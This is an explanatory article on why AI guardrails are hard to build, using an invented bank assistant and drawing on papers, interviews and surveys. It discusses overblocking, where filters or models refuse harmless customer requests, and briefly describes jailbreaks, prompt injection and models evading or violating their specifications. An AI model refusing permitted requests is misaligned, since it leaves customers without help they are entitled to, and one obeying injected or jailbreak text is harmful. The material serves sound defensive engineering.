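# Why AI guardrails are hard to implement, and how engineering teams deal with it

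## What a guardrail is and where it sits in an AI product

A guardrail is a check outside or around the language model (the program that reads and writes the text). It allows, blocks, changes or redirects an input, an output or an action according to a policy, the written rules for what the product should allow or stop. A list of banned words can be a guardrail, and so can a second language model that checks every answer against the policy. Slack, the workplace messaging service, uses several kinds of guardrails in its AI features, including filters for violent language and for web addresses that may be used for phishing. It describes them as an additional layer on top of the safety measures inside the models it uses.

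Developers combine several such checks because any one of them will sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired for policymakers, calls this strategy defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

### One message through a bank's assistant

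The running example here is an invented bank assistant that borrows from two real ones, both described in papers by their builders. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NatWest, a British bank, that questions customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and routes each case to the right team. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Ryt Bank in Malaysia that carries out transfers. The invented assistant answers questions about accounts and cards, takes fraud reports, freezes cards and moves money, but it must not give investment advice.

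Suppose a customer writes that someone took £200 from her account last night, and asks the assistant to freeze her card.

An input check examines the message before it reaches the main model. The check can reject a message or alter it, such as by masking sensitive data, as NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains. NatWest uses a general filter from Amazon's cloud service against harmful and manipulative content, and adds its own controls to block unauthorised product requests, probing into the bank's internal processes and messages not in English. At Ryt Bank, the check returns a small structured record containing a safe or unsafe label, the category of violation and a message for the customer. The theft report should pass, but a crude filter would wrongly block it, because people who report fraud have to talk about crime and accuse others of it. NatWest's testers confirmed that the bank's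 guardrails let relevant accusations through.

The main model then reads the message together with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. NatWest's system prompt has sections on the agent's role, its standards of behaviour and the order of its questions, plus a list of don'ts. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether assistants stay on their assigned subject, includes a sample assistant called BankHelper, whose prompt bars it from executing transactions and from giving financial, tax or legal advice. These prompts set policy, but nothing outside the model enforces them. A model can fail to follow its instructions, which is one reason for having the other checks.

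To answer, the assistant fetches the bank's page on stolen cards. A retrieval check can filter such documents so that only trusted text reaches the model. Filtering matters because a message or document may contain a prompt injection, which is text that looks like instructions and overrides the developer's. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get the model to produce what its rules forbid.

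Next the model proposes freezing the card by calling a tool (a function in the bank's software). Ordinary code can check this proposal. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for customer service at financial institutions, in which one model call proposes a service action and the registered object it concerns. Fixed code then checks the identifiers and applies a versioned set of rules before anything happens. If the rules block the proposal, the controller may not fall back on the model's second choice. Ryt Bank's software likewise applies balance checks, transfer limits and money-laundering screening, then shows a summary that the customer must approve, decline or edit.

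These are probably the most reliable checks on the path, because the wording of a request can't change whether a card belongs to the customer. But if the model misreads "freeze" as "cancel", the request still passes as a valid cancellation of the customer's card. The customer catches that mistake when asked to confirm the cancellation.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect. According to the same document, OpenAI's software kit for agents runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer. If the assistant hands the case to a second agent that freezes cards, neither check covers the hand-over.

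The output check runs last. For example, if the draft answer gives a two-day limit for refunds but the bank's page gives ten days, a grounding check compares the answer with the retrieved text and flags the mismatch. In addition to checks on input, retrieval, tools and output, NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists one on the course of the conversation. It describes input and output checks as the most common.

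A flag has no effect unless someone has decided what should follow it. Suppose the customer asks whether she should put what is left into gold. *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, part of the documentation for Amazon's cloud service AWS, uses almost the same example. The bank names a topic, defines it in at most 200 characters and may add up to five sample phrases. When the guardrail detects the topic, it either replaces the reply with a fixed message or only reports the detection and lets the conversation continue.

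Other products try to correct the answer or bring in a person. In *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, the guard is a proxy between the user and the model. When an answer fails a check, the guard can send the model a repair prompt and check the revision before releasing it. This is awkward when the answer appears word by word, because the product would have to remove text the user has already seen. NatWest's agent transfers customers who show signs of vulnerability to a specialist team by phone. For risky actions, OpenAI's kit can pause the run, store its state and resume after a person approves.

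A blocked message can still be stored. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that blocked content appears as plain text in the service's invocation logs if the customer has turned them on. A bank that blocks messages containing account numbers may therefore be storing those numbers in its logs without realizing it.

### Trained refusals and external checks

If the customer had asked how to build a bomb, the main model would very likely have refused even without a guardrail, because its developer trained it to. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls this behaviour an embedded rail and contrasts it with programmable rails, which the builder of a product adds from outside the model. The bank can't easily change an embedded rail at run time, but it can rewrite a programmable one in an afternoon and keep it when it switches to another model.

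The two also block different requests. Trained refusals reflect one developer's view of what no user should get. A general-purpose model has no reason to refuse a question about whether to buy gold, which is harmless in most settings, but this bank objects to it because of its own legal exposure.

Where training and an external check overlap, the check still catches some of what training misses. Rebedea and colleagues took the most harmful prompts from a public collection, added an equal number of helpful ones and gave them to gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. The model alone blocked 93% of the harmful prompts. With checks on both input and output, the system blocked nearly 99% of them, but also 2% of the helpful requests. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the model is long outdated and the test used prompts from the two ends of the scale, which are easy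 to tell apart. Some improvement from adding checks is still plausible, though the paper advises against relying on programmable rails alone for safety.

When an AI product turns away a permitted request, which is called a false refusal, the customer can't tell whether a filter or the model's training caused it. The engineers need to know, because loosening the filter won't fix a refusal that comes from the model.

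### Kinds of external guardrail

The external kinds differ most in how they take in the policy, and so in how much work a change of policy makes.

Fixed rules and word lists are the simplest guardrails. They check text or a structured request for a match. The word filters in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* match exact words, so they suit competitors' names and profanity but can't catch a paraphrase. When the policy changes, someone edits the list or the code. The rules that Cao and colleagues place in front of the bank's services are also of this type, and they show that simple rules can be effective when they check an identifier rather than a sentence.

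A fine-tuned classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on labelled examples. It takes in text and outputs a label or a score for each category of harm. The product team then sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a flag. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier isn't given the policy itself. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier infers the boundary between allowed and disallowed text from those labels. If the bank decides to stop treating an explanation of what a bond is as investment advice, the team has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

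Safety-tuned language models move the list of harms into the input. The early case is Llama Guard, from Meta, which Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built because the moderation tools of the day enforced fixed policies and did not distinguish what a user asks from what an AI answers. Llama Guard receives four things:

- a numbered list of categories, with descriptions of what is safe and unsafe in each
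- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's
- the conversation
- the format for the verdict

It returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories violated. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the AI suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

Meta trained it on six categories (violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm, criminal planning), using a little under 14,000 labelled prompts and responses and holding back a quarter of them for evaluation. None of these categories covers the question about gold. For some training examples, Meta deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge by the list it was given rather than by a general sense of what is harmful. A team with a new policy can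 therefore start by writing a new list, perhaps with two to four examples per category, and fine-tune the model if that works poorly.

Scripted dialogue flows control where a conversation may go. In NeMo Guardrails, which Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA released in 2023, the language model first reduces each message to a short standard phrase for its meaning. If the developer has written a flow for that phrase, the software takes the next step from the flow and the model words the reply. For a political question, the next step might be to say that the assistant cannot answer. To change a policy, developers write or edit flows and supply sample messages for each phrase, with at least three needed for good performance. When no flow matches, the model decides the next step itself, so the flows only protect conversations that the developer anticipated.

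An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted with a policy so that it acts as a guardrail. It reads a text and returns a verdict such as "block" or "allow". In principle, the team can change the policy just by editing the prompt. But Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that judges are sensitive to small edits, and that many hosted models don't return a score with the verdict. Because of this sensitivity, rewording a sentence about bonds may change verdicts on unrelated topics, so the team should rerun its tests after each edit. Without a score, there is no threshold to adjust, and the team can only control the judge through the wording of the prompt.

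OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a judge and a safety-tuned model. OpenAI tuned it for classification, but it applies whatever policy the developer supplies and returns its reasoning with the verdict. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. Gpt-oss-safeguard is also slower than a small classifier and costs more to run. Flexible guardrails therefore haven't made rigid ones obsolete, and a bank might sensibly use a word list, a classifier and a judge at different points on the same path.

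### The four outcomes

Any guardrail that returns a yes or a no can be right in two ways and wrong in two. To use invented numbers, suppose the bank's input check handles 1,000 messages, 20 of which break the policy.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 18 (correct block) | 2 (miss) | 20 |
| Permitted | 30 (false positive) | 950 (correct pass) | 980 |

Jawad and colleagues define two rates from such a table. The missed-attack rate is the share of forbidden messages that get through, here 2/20, or 10%. The benign pass rate is the share of permitted messages that get through, here 950/980, or about 97%. The two rates have different denominators, so you can't calculate one from the other.

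Overall accuracy combines the two kinds of error into one number. The check in the table is right 968 times in 1,000, or 96.8%. A check that flagged nothing would score higher, at 98%, because only 20 of the 1,000 messages are forbidden. When forbidden messages are this rare, error rates that look small can also cause problems at scale.

Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's input guardrails detected prompt injection and hate speech with over 98% accuracy on a test set of thousands of attacks and benign examples. That is respectable, but accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so readers can't tell how many of the remaining errors were attacks let through and how many were legitimate messages blocked. For hand-overs to human teams, they report both precision (the share of hand-overs that were warranted) and recall (the share of warranted hand-overs that happened), each above 90%.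 With recall just above 90%, the system would still fail to hand over almost one in ten customers who needed a person.

### What a team has to get right

The bank's team has six things to build and maintain. It needs a policy precise enough to settle whether explaining a bond is investment advice, and a filter that applies the policy to messages as customers write them, including typos. It has to choose how strict the filter should be, knowing that lowering either the 30 or the 2 in the table tends to raise the other. It has to decide what happens to flagged messages, so that the customer who asked about gold still gets a useful reply. The system must finish every check within the time a customer will wait, and the team must decide what it does when a check fails to respond. For sensitive actions, OpenAI's guidance is to refuse if the review times out.

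Guardrails also need ongoing upkeep after launch. When someone reports a new jailbreak to Ryt Bank, the team changes the guardrail's prompt within hours, for instance by adding a phrase to a blocklist, and later trains the guardrail model to catch that kind of attack.

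## What teams say is difficult

Researchers have interviewed people who build language models into products, but in the main studies guardrails come up only as part of discussions about testing, product quality or security work. Surveys of companies are much larger, but they mostly collect managers' answers about AI governance in general. Builders' accounts of their own projects are the most specific evidence, but also the hardest to check.

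### Overblocking and false confidence at Microsoft

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues studied product teams at Microsoft that were adding language models to their software. They interviewed 26 people, mostly engineers, managers and data scientists, then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to code repositories containing language-model code. Fewer than 3% replied (332 people), and only 182 of them went on to the questions about language models. One engineer mentions having to retest when a team switches "from 3.5 to four", so the interviews date from an early generation of OpenAI's models.

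In the survey, 44.2% of respondents had tried "establishing extensive guardrails", and almost all of them (41.3% of respondents) found the guardrails at least somewhat useful. The study's definition of a guardrail covers both jailbreak filters and simple checks that a response has the right format, so someone whose code rejects malformed output could have answered yes. Nahar and colleagues say they did not rigorously evaluate how well any of the practices work.

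In an interview, one engineer listed three levels of guardrail: the model's training, the instructions in the prompt, and filters on the input and output. Nahar and colleagues count only the filters as a real guardrail and treat the engineer's list as an example of a false sense of security. That seems right, because the first two levels both depend on the same model behaving well, so a jailbreak that gets past one may well get past the other.

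Another participant said that their team did not understand how sensitive its guardrails were. The team learned that a feature was overblocking (refusing harmless requests) when an experienced user complained online. Microsoft maintains shared guard lists for all its products, which saves each team work but may make this problem worse, since a team that inherits a filter has less reason to learn how the filter handles its customers' messages.

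Privacy is probably part of the reason the team learned of the problem from a stranger's post. Microsoft's rules kept developers from reading customers' conversations, which several interviewees described as a serious obstacle to improving their products. False positives are especially hard to notice under such rules because they don't cause a crash. If the bank's filter blocked customers who described a theft, the logs would look as if the guardrail were working correctly.

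Some Microsoft teams used a language model to assess the quality of the anonymised conversations. About a quarter of survey respondents had tried this. But 65.6% said evaluations by language models were unreliable and often needed repeating, so a team that uses one model to check another still needs people to review a sample.

### The software around the filter

Seroussi's *What No One Tells You About Guardrails* is the most detailed account of a single guardrail project. Seroussi added guardrails to an internal platform that Tribe AI, a consultancy, uses to build products for clients. The account is Tribe's own and ends by offering the platform to readers who want to avoid the same trouble, so Tribe has a commercial interest in making guardrails look difficult.

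Tribe's head of AI engineering estimated about a week of full-time work. The project took three times as long.

Very little of that time went into the filter. The first version was a mock guardrail that flagged a few trigger words, which let the team build and test everything around it. Seroussi later wrote a working guardrail in a couple of hours using regular expressions (patterns for matching text). The difficult part was designing a common interface for different guardrails and making sure every path through the system had a check.

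On the first day, the team came up with a long list of questions that none of them had looked into, such as whether a guardrail should only reject messages or also edit them, which suppliers' guardrails the platform should support, and which parts of the platform they should cover. These are ordinary design questions, but an estimate made before anyone has answered them is mostly a guess. The work may have overrun as much because the estimate was poor as because the task was difficult.

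Replies that appear word by word caused more trouble. To avoid holding back the whole reply for inspection, Seroussi's team decided to pause the output at regular intervals to check the partial reply, then check once more at the end. If a late check fails, the platform relies on the product's developers to remove the text already on the screen.

Then the list of things to guard grew. Users could upload PDFs, and agents could search the web and execute code, so forbidden text could enter by routes other than the chat box. Images and voice needed checks too. A customer using the bank's assistant might upload a photograph of a letter, and a filter that reads only typed messages would miss the letter's contents. Not every product needs all of these checks, so the team let each one be switched off.

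Tribe also had to avoid depending on one supplier. It started with AWS's guardrails, but some of its clients don't use AWS. The team therefore called AWS's guardrail as a separate service rather than having AWS apply it as part of a model call. This may add some delay, but it lets the platform combine any guardrail with any model.

One project isn't enough to establish how much longer guardrails usually take than teams expect, but a second account also attributes much of the effort to the software around the checks. *Designing and implementing LLM guardrails components in production environments* (2025), an experience paper from a software-engineering conference, describes tools for preventing problems such as leaks of confidential data. The team first built a quick monolith (one program that contained everything) and later moved to microservices (small programs that run separately and call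 one another). The team reports that the change made the tools faster and easier to maintain and extend. The change also let the team release the main component as open source.

A plausible reason for those gains is that when each check runs as its own service, engineers can give a slow classifier more computing power, or replace it, without changing the word lists. However, each extra service can also fail or respond late. A product with one word list and one classifier would probably gain little from the split, and the team's decision to start with something quick looks sensible even though it had to rebuild later.

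### Test results that do not lead to repairs

A team with guardrails running still has to find out why they go wrong. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate products built on language models. Their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies. One participant worked on content moderation and another on filtering media content, but most worked on things like document search and chat assistants.

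Seventeen of the 19 described what the researchers call the results-actionability gap, in which a team collects evaluation results but can't turn them into improvements. Sometimes the result is too vague. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers accepted this but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's tone, the length of its answers or the order of its questions.

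Precise scores can be just as unhelpful when a team hasn't decided how to act on them. One participant asked colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 on groundedness, the property the bank's grounding check is supposed to protect. The best answer she got was that the team would monitor for trends. When she asked whether it would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody replied.

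The other cause of the gap is that many components affect each answer. One participant described failures caused by a combination of six things, which the team could only tell apart by developing a separate set of tests. Guardrails add to the difficulty, because a count of customers wrongly turned away doesn't show whether the filter or the main model refused them. An engineer who loosens the filter when the model is at fault will let more harmful messages through without helping those customers.

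Teams are even less likely to fix problems when results arrive late. One participant described teams that learned about a problem just before launch, released the product anyway and never returned to the problem.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest three remedies. Before building a component, the team should write down its most likely failure, how to detect it and what they could adjust in response. The team should also keep a shared record of what it observes and tries. When something goes wrong, it should change one thing at a time and measure the effect.

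This is good advice and takes little effort to follow, although changing one thing at a time can miss faults that appear only when two components interact. The evidence for it is thin, because the researchers drew the remedies from related work and from what successful teams told them, and did not compare teams that used the remedies with teams that didn't. One participant's team reported saving weeks by keeping evaluation records.

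Much of this testing still depends on people. Nahar and colleagues found that 76.6% of their respondents reported manual effort in evaluation. (Van der Maden and colleagues repeat the number as the share of teams' effort that goes into manual testing, which is a different and much stronger claim.)

### Filters that lack context

Some failures come from information that the filter never receives. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, the units that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, and had used language models. Deciding whether an alert is harmless is very similar to deciding whether a message breaks a policy, and these people have long experience with false alarms, so the study is relevant even though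 it isn't about guardrails.

One manager's language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft, and the model had no access to the backup schedule. A bank could easily have the same problem. A customer might write "Move all my money to this account tonight" because they are changing banks or because a scammer has them on the phone. A filter that receives only that sentence can't distinguish the two cases, however well the team has trained it.

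About half of the participants traced unreliable answers to missing context. Several blamed their own organisations, which could not supply the model with the right data. One engineer said many customers had bought security products that don't work well together, so getting at the data was the significant challenge. If this holds for guardrails too, access to the customer's account history will sometimes help more than a better classifier, though that access brings its own privacy problems.

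Thurner and colleagues marked whether a participant had experienced each claim or only imagined it, a distinction that matters for the suggested remedies. One security chief suggested comparing new alerts with past ones so that the model could recognise familiar patterns and recommend what had worked before. The researchers agree that this history might make the model's answers less generic, but no participant reported having built such a system, so the idea is an informed guess.

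Participants also disagreed about letting a model act on its own conclusions. One analyst considered automated responses to attacks too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. They may both be right, depending on the action. At the bank, freezing a card by mistake is a nuisance that staff can reverse, while sending money to the wrong person may be permanent. It therefore makes sense to automate card freezes much sooner than transfers.

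As participants in a study by Thurner and colleagues handed more work to language models, their main worry shifted from false alarms to attacks that nobody notices because people have stopped checking. The participants were volunteers, mostly in Western Europe, who were interested enough in language models to join. The researchers reported these perceptions but did not measure how many attacks the models missed.

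### How companies rank the barriers

If technical complexity were the main thing holding companies back, it ought to come first when surveys ask them about obstacles. It doesn't.

The consultancy McKinsey has run two surveys about responsible AI, a broad term for the policies and controls that keep AI systems safe, fair and reliable. *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the first, of more than 750 leaders in 38 countries. *State of AI trust in 2026* describes the second, of about 500 organisations, which ran from December 2025 to January 2026. The full rankings are in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. Stanford's chapter uses the same survey data as McKinsey, so it doesn't independently confirm McKinsey's findings.

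The second survey asked about obstacles to responsible-AI measures and, in a separate question, obstacles to using AI agents at full scale. The table gives the share of respondents who named each obstacle. A dash means the published results don't list the obstacle for that question.

| Obstacle | Responsible AI, first survey | Responsible AI, second survey | Scaling agents, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
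| Security and risk concerns | – | – | 62% |
| Knowledge and training gaps | 51% | 59% | – |
| Resource or budget constraints | 45% | 48% | 34% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% | 38% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| Gaps in responsible-AI tools and controls | – | – | 36% |
| Organisational resistance | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% | 9% |

Technical limitations rank fourth among the obstacles to responsible AI, behind knowledge gaps, budgets and regulatory uncertainty. For agents, they tie for second with regulatory uncertainty, far behind security and risk. Secondary reports that rank technical limitations below security concerns are therefore correct only for agents. Readers can't use this survey to rank security against knowledge gaps, because the responsible AI results don't list security and the agent results don't list knowledge gaps.

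I would not take the ranking as proof that the engineering is easy. "Security and risk concerns" and "technical limitations" overlap a great deal. A bank manager who worries that an agent will send money to a thief would choose the first, while the engineer who has to prevent it might choose the second. A shortage of trained staff can also be a sign that the work is hard. The 36% who named gaps in tools and controls may be talking about missing guardrails, although that category covers much else too.

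The choice of respondents probably affects the order too. Everyone in the second survey had responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk management or AI investment, and people who work in risk can be expected to mention it. The first survey drew on a different range of jobs, including engineering, law and finance, so some of the rise in technical limitations from 32% to 38% could come from asking different people. Stanford HAI notes that neither survey included respondents in China.

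The survey gives some idea of how far companies have got with controls on agents. While 44% considered unintended or autonomous actions by AI systems a relevant risk, only 29% were actively working to reduce it.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that in a separate survey by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, nearly 60% of businesses planned to have employees validate each of their agents' outputs, and 43% had identified high-risk uses in which they would not let agents act alone. Both measures help a company cope with automatic checks it doesn't fully trust. Identifying high-risk uses seems more sustainable, because having a person check every output removes much of the reason for using an agent.

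### Where the difficulties fall

The interviews also suggest that guardrail policies are hard to write and keep up to date. One interviewee at Microsoft said the hardest thing had been answering "What is a bug?", which had started many arguments in the team. A guardrail needs an even more exact answer, because the filter must decide every case. Policies also don't transfer well between products. One of van der Maden's participants asked how a block list could work for a music catalogue, where lyrics contain every swear word and one artist is called Child Abuse.

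Maintaining guardrails takes a lot of work, partly because so many changes require new tests. A Microsoft engineer said that the team had to retest after changing the filters, the system prompt or the model. Changing the model also meant repeating the tests against deliberate attacks and getting new approval from an internal safety board. Such rules protect users, but they also give teams a reason to put off small improvements to a filter that blocks too much.

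The evidence is weakest on what should happen after a guardrail flags something. Seroussi describes the problem of text that is already on the screen by then, but none of these studies measured what users do when a guardrail refuses their request. The table matches the reported difficulties to the six parts of the bank team's job and shows how directly each source deals with guardrails.

| Part of the job | Reported difficulty | Evidence |
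|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | Teams disagree about what counts as a fault, and word lists don't transfer between products | Indirect: Nahar and colleagues and van der Maden and colleagues, on product evaluation |
| Building the filter | The model lacks facts about the customer or organisation | Indirect: Thurner and colleagues, on security alerts |
| Choosing the strictness | The team doesn't know how sensitive its guardrails are | Direct, but a few interviewees: Nahar and colleagues |
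| Handling flagged messages | A late check fails after the user has read part of the reply | Direct, but one project: Seroussi |
| Running the system | Checks must cover many inputs and work with different suppliers | Direct, from builders: Seroussi |
| Upkeep | Changes to filters, prompts or models require new tests | Partly direct: Nahar and colleagues, on language-model features including filters |

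## Writing down what is allowed

The bank in the running example tells its staff not to give personal investment advice. Staff can follow that rule because they are trained and can ask a manager about an odd case. A guardrail has only the wording of the rule and the text it is checking, and it must return a verdict every time. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on content moderation with language models, explains that companies used to judge a policy mainly by how clear and usable human moderators found it. Moderators' opinions are weak evidence that a model will apply the policy correctly.

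OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and end up with gaps in protection or overly broad filtering. OpenAI was releasing ready-made policies at the time, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. But even a single short rule can cause the same problem.

### Eight messages to the bank

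Suppose two careful employees, Maya and Tom, apply "no personal investment advice" to eight customer messages. Maya concentrates on the word "personal", so she blocks investment questions that involve the customer's own circumstances. Tom concentrates on "advice" and blocks a question if a direct answer would recommend an investment to anyone. The last column gives the verdict under a rewritten rule, set out below. (An ISA is a British tax-free account with a yearly limit on deposits.)

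| Message | Maya | Tom | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is gold a good investment right now? | Allow | Block | Block |
| I retire in three years. What is a bond fund? | Block | Allow | Allow |
| What do people my age invest in? | Block | Allow | Block |
| My sister has £5,000 to invest. What should she buy? | Allow | Block | Block |
| How much more can I pay into my ISA this year? | Block | Allow | Allow |
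| Should I clear my credit card before I buy shares? | Block | Allow | Refer to an adviser |
| Move £2,000 to my investment account. | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A man on the phone says I must put my savings into crypto tonight. Should I? | Block | Block | Send to the fraud team |

Maya and Tom disagree about six of the eight. Tom allows the credit-card question, for instance, because he expects an answer about debt. Their agreement about the man on the phone is more worrying, because both apply the rule correctly and a customer who is probably being scammed gets a standard refusal.

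The rule has other gaps. It restricts the assistant's answers, but an input check runs on the customer's requests, so someone has to specify which requests would lead to a forbidden answer. The rule also leaves unclear whether a savings account counts as an investment.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety organisation ROOST for a model that reads policies, recommends four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what violates the policy and what doesn't, and short examples near the boundary. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually". The policy should also state which rule wins in a conflict and where unclear cases go for human review. On that pattern, the bank's rule might become:

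- Instruction: Judge the customer's latest message, using the earlier conversation as context. Return FRAUD, REFER, BLOCK or ALLOW, with the number of the rule that decided it.
- Definitions: An investment is an asset whose price can fall, such as shares, bonds, funds, gold or cryptocurrency. Cash savings are not investments. A recommendation is any statement that an investment is a good or bad choice, for the customer or anyone else. Saying what similar people choose counts as a recommendation.
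- Rule 1, FRAUD: The customer reports that someone is pressing them to move or invest money.
- Rule 2, REFER: The customer is choosing between investing and another use of the same money, such as repaying a debt.
- Rule 3, BLOCK: A direct answer would contain a recommendation.
- Rule 4, ALLOW: Everything else, including explanations of how investments work, facts about the customer's accounts and instructions to move money. Mentioning age, income or plans does not change this.
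- Precedence: Apply the lowest-numbered rule that fits.

Rule 1 is an exception to Rule 3, but it doesn't create a loophole, because a customer who makes up a story about a pushy caller reaches the fraud team and still gets no investment tip.

The old rule left open whether "What do people my age invest in?" is a request for a recommendation. Someone at the bank had to decide that it is, and another bank might reasonably publish the statistics instead. The rewritten rule will also apply to messages that nobody foresaw. Rule 3 now blocks "Is this a bad time to sell my house?" because a house is an asset whose price can fall, and the bank may not have intended that.

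OpenAI's guide suggests including four to six examples, so the bank could put some of the eight messages in the policy and keep the rest for testing. Early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) is the best length, though the model gives reasonable output with policies of around 10,000. The bank's rule fits within 600 tokens even with six examples. It wouldn't fit in the 200 characters AWS allows for defining a denied topic, so the choice of tool can limit how precise a policy is.

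### Ambiguity in a published specification

A longer document written by specialists can have the same problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) examined model specifications, the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. Developers use them mainly to train models rather than to run filters, but they are hard to write in much the same way.

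The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. Doing as the user asks conflicts with giving sound business advice.

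Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification to find out whether the written rules were at fault. Three language models judged compliance by majority vote. They found that all five models violated the specification in 0.7% of scenarios where the models largely agreed, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five models give very different answers and none complies, the rules may not allow a compliant answer. In one example, refusing a risky request violated the instruction to assume good intentions, while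 answering it violated the safety rules.

The judges also often disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan risk, and the model gave a simplified educational example. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the answer compliant. OpenAI's o3 classified it as financial advice without the necessary disclaimer, citing a section titled "Avoid regulated advice".

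These numbers are higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Some of the disagreement could also come from weak judging, since the study has no comparable figure for human judges, but the researchers checked the disputed cases and attribute most of them to different readings of the text. The method is still useful for a team with a much smaller policy. The bank could run two or three judges over a sample of messages and read only the ones they disagree on, which would help it find unclear sentences in its policy with little effort.

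### Anthropic's four categories of cyber request

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed list of what the safety classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should and should not block in cybersecurity. Much of cybersecurity is dual use, because the skills that protect a system also help someone break into it. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
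|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
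| Benign | Writing secure code, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

This policy is far more usable than "no help with hacking" because an engineer can turn each entry into test cases and a customer can see roughly what to expect. Some boundaries are still hard to draw. A request to explain why a piece of malware crashes, for example, could be an attempt to study how it works, which is benign, or to debug it, which is prohibited.

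Much of what is allowed depends on two tests. One is how much a capability favours attackers over defenders. Anthropic prohibits ransomware because it helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. But Anthropic doesn't apply this test mechanically. It acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading security software, yet it prohibits help with evasion because the potential harm is high and real attacks often involve it.

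The other test is whether other widely available models can already do the task. Anthropic applies it to finding software vulnerabilities, which helps defenders repair their systems but can also lead to an attack. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw mostly hurts defenders if many models can find it, but if only Fable 5 can, a jailbreak would give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

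Because of this test, requests to find a certain kind of flaw move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a model that can find such flaws, even if nobody edits the policy. Anthropic illustrates this shift in a related scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks, using Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell at that time would have given attackers a new capability. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output gives them nothing new.

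This means an engineering team's labels go out of date. A "block" label assigned in January may be wrong by June, and the team has to follow other companies' releases to find out. The test is also hard to apply to a single request. If a user pastes in some code and asks for its flaws, nobody can say how hard those flaws are to find until someone has found them. If several developers adopted the test, the least cautious one would in effect set the boundary for all of them.

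The text of a request also doesn't show whether the user has permission. "Get administrator access to this server" is routine work for a tester hired by the server's owner, but a crime for an intruder. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Wording the rules more precisely can't solve this, because an intruder can also claim to have permission. The product needs to confirm it from another source, such as a verified account or a contract on file.

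### Getting the policy into the filter

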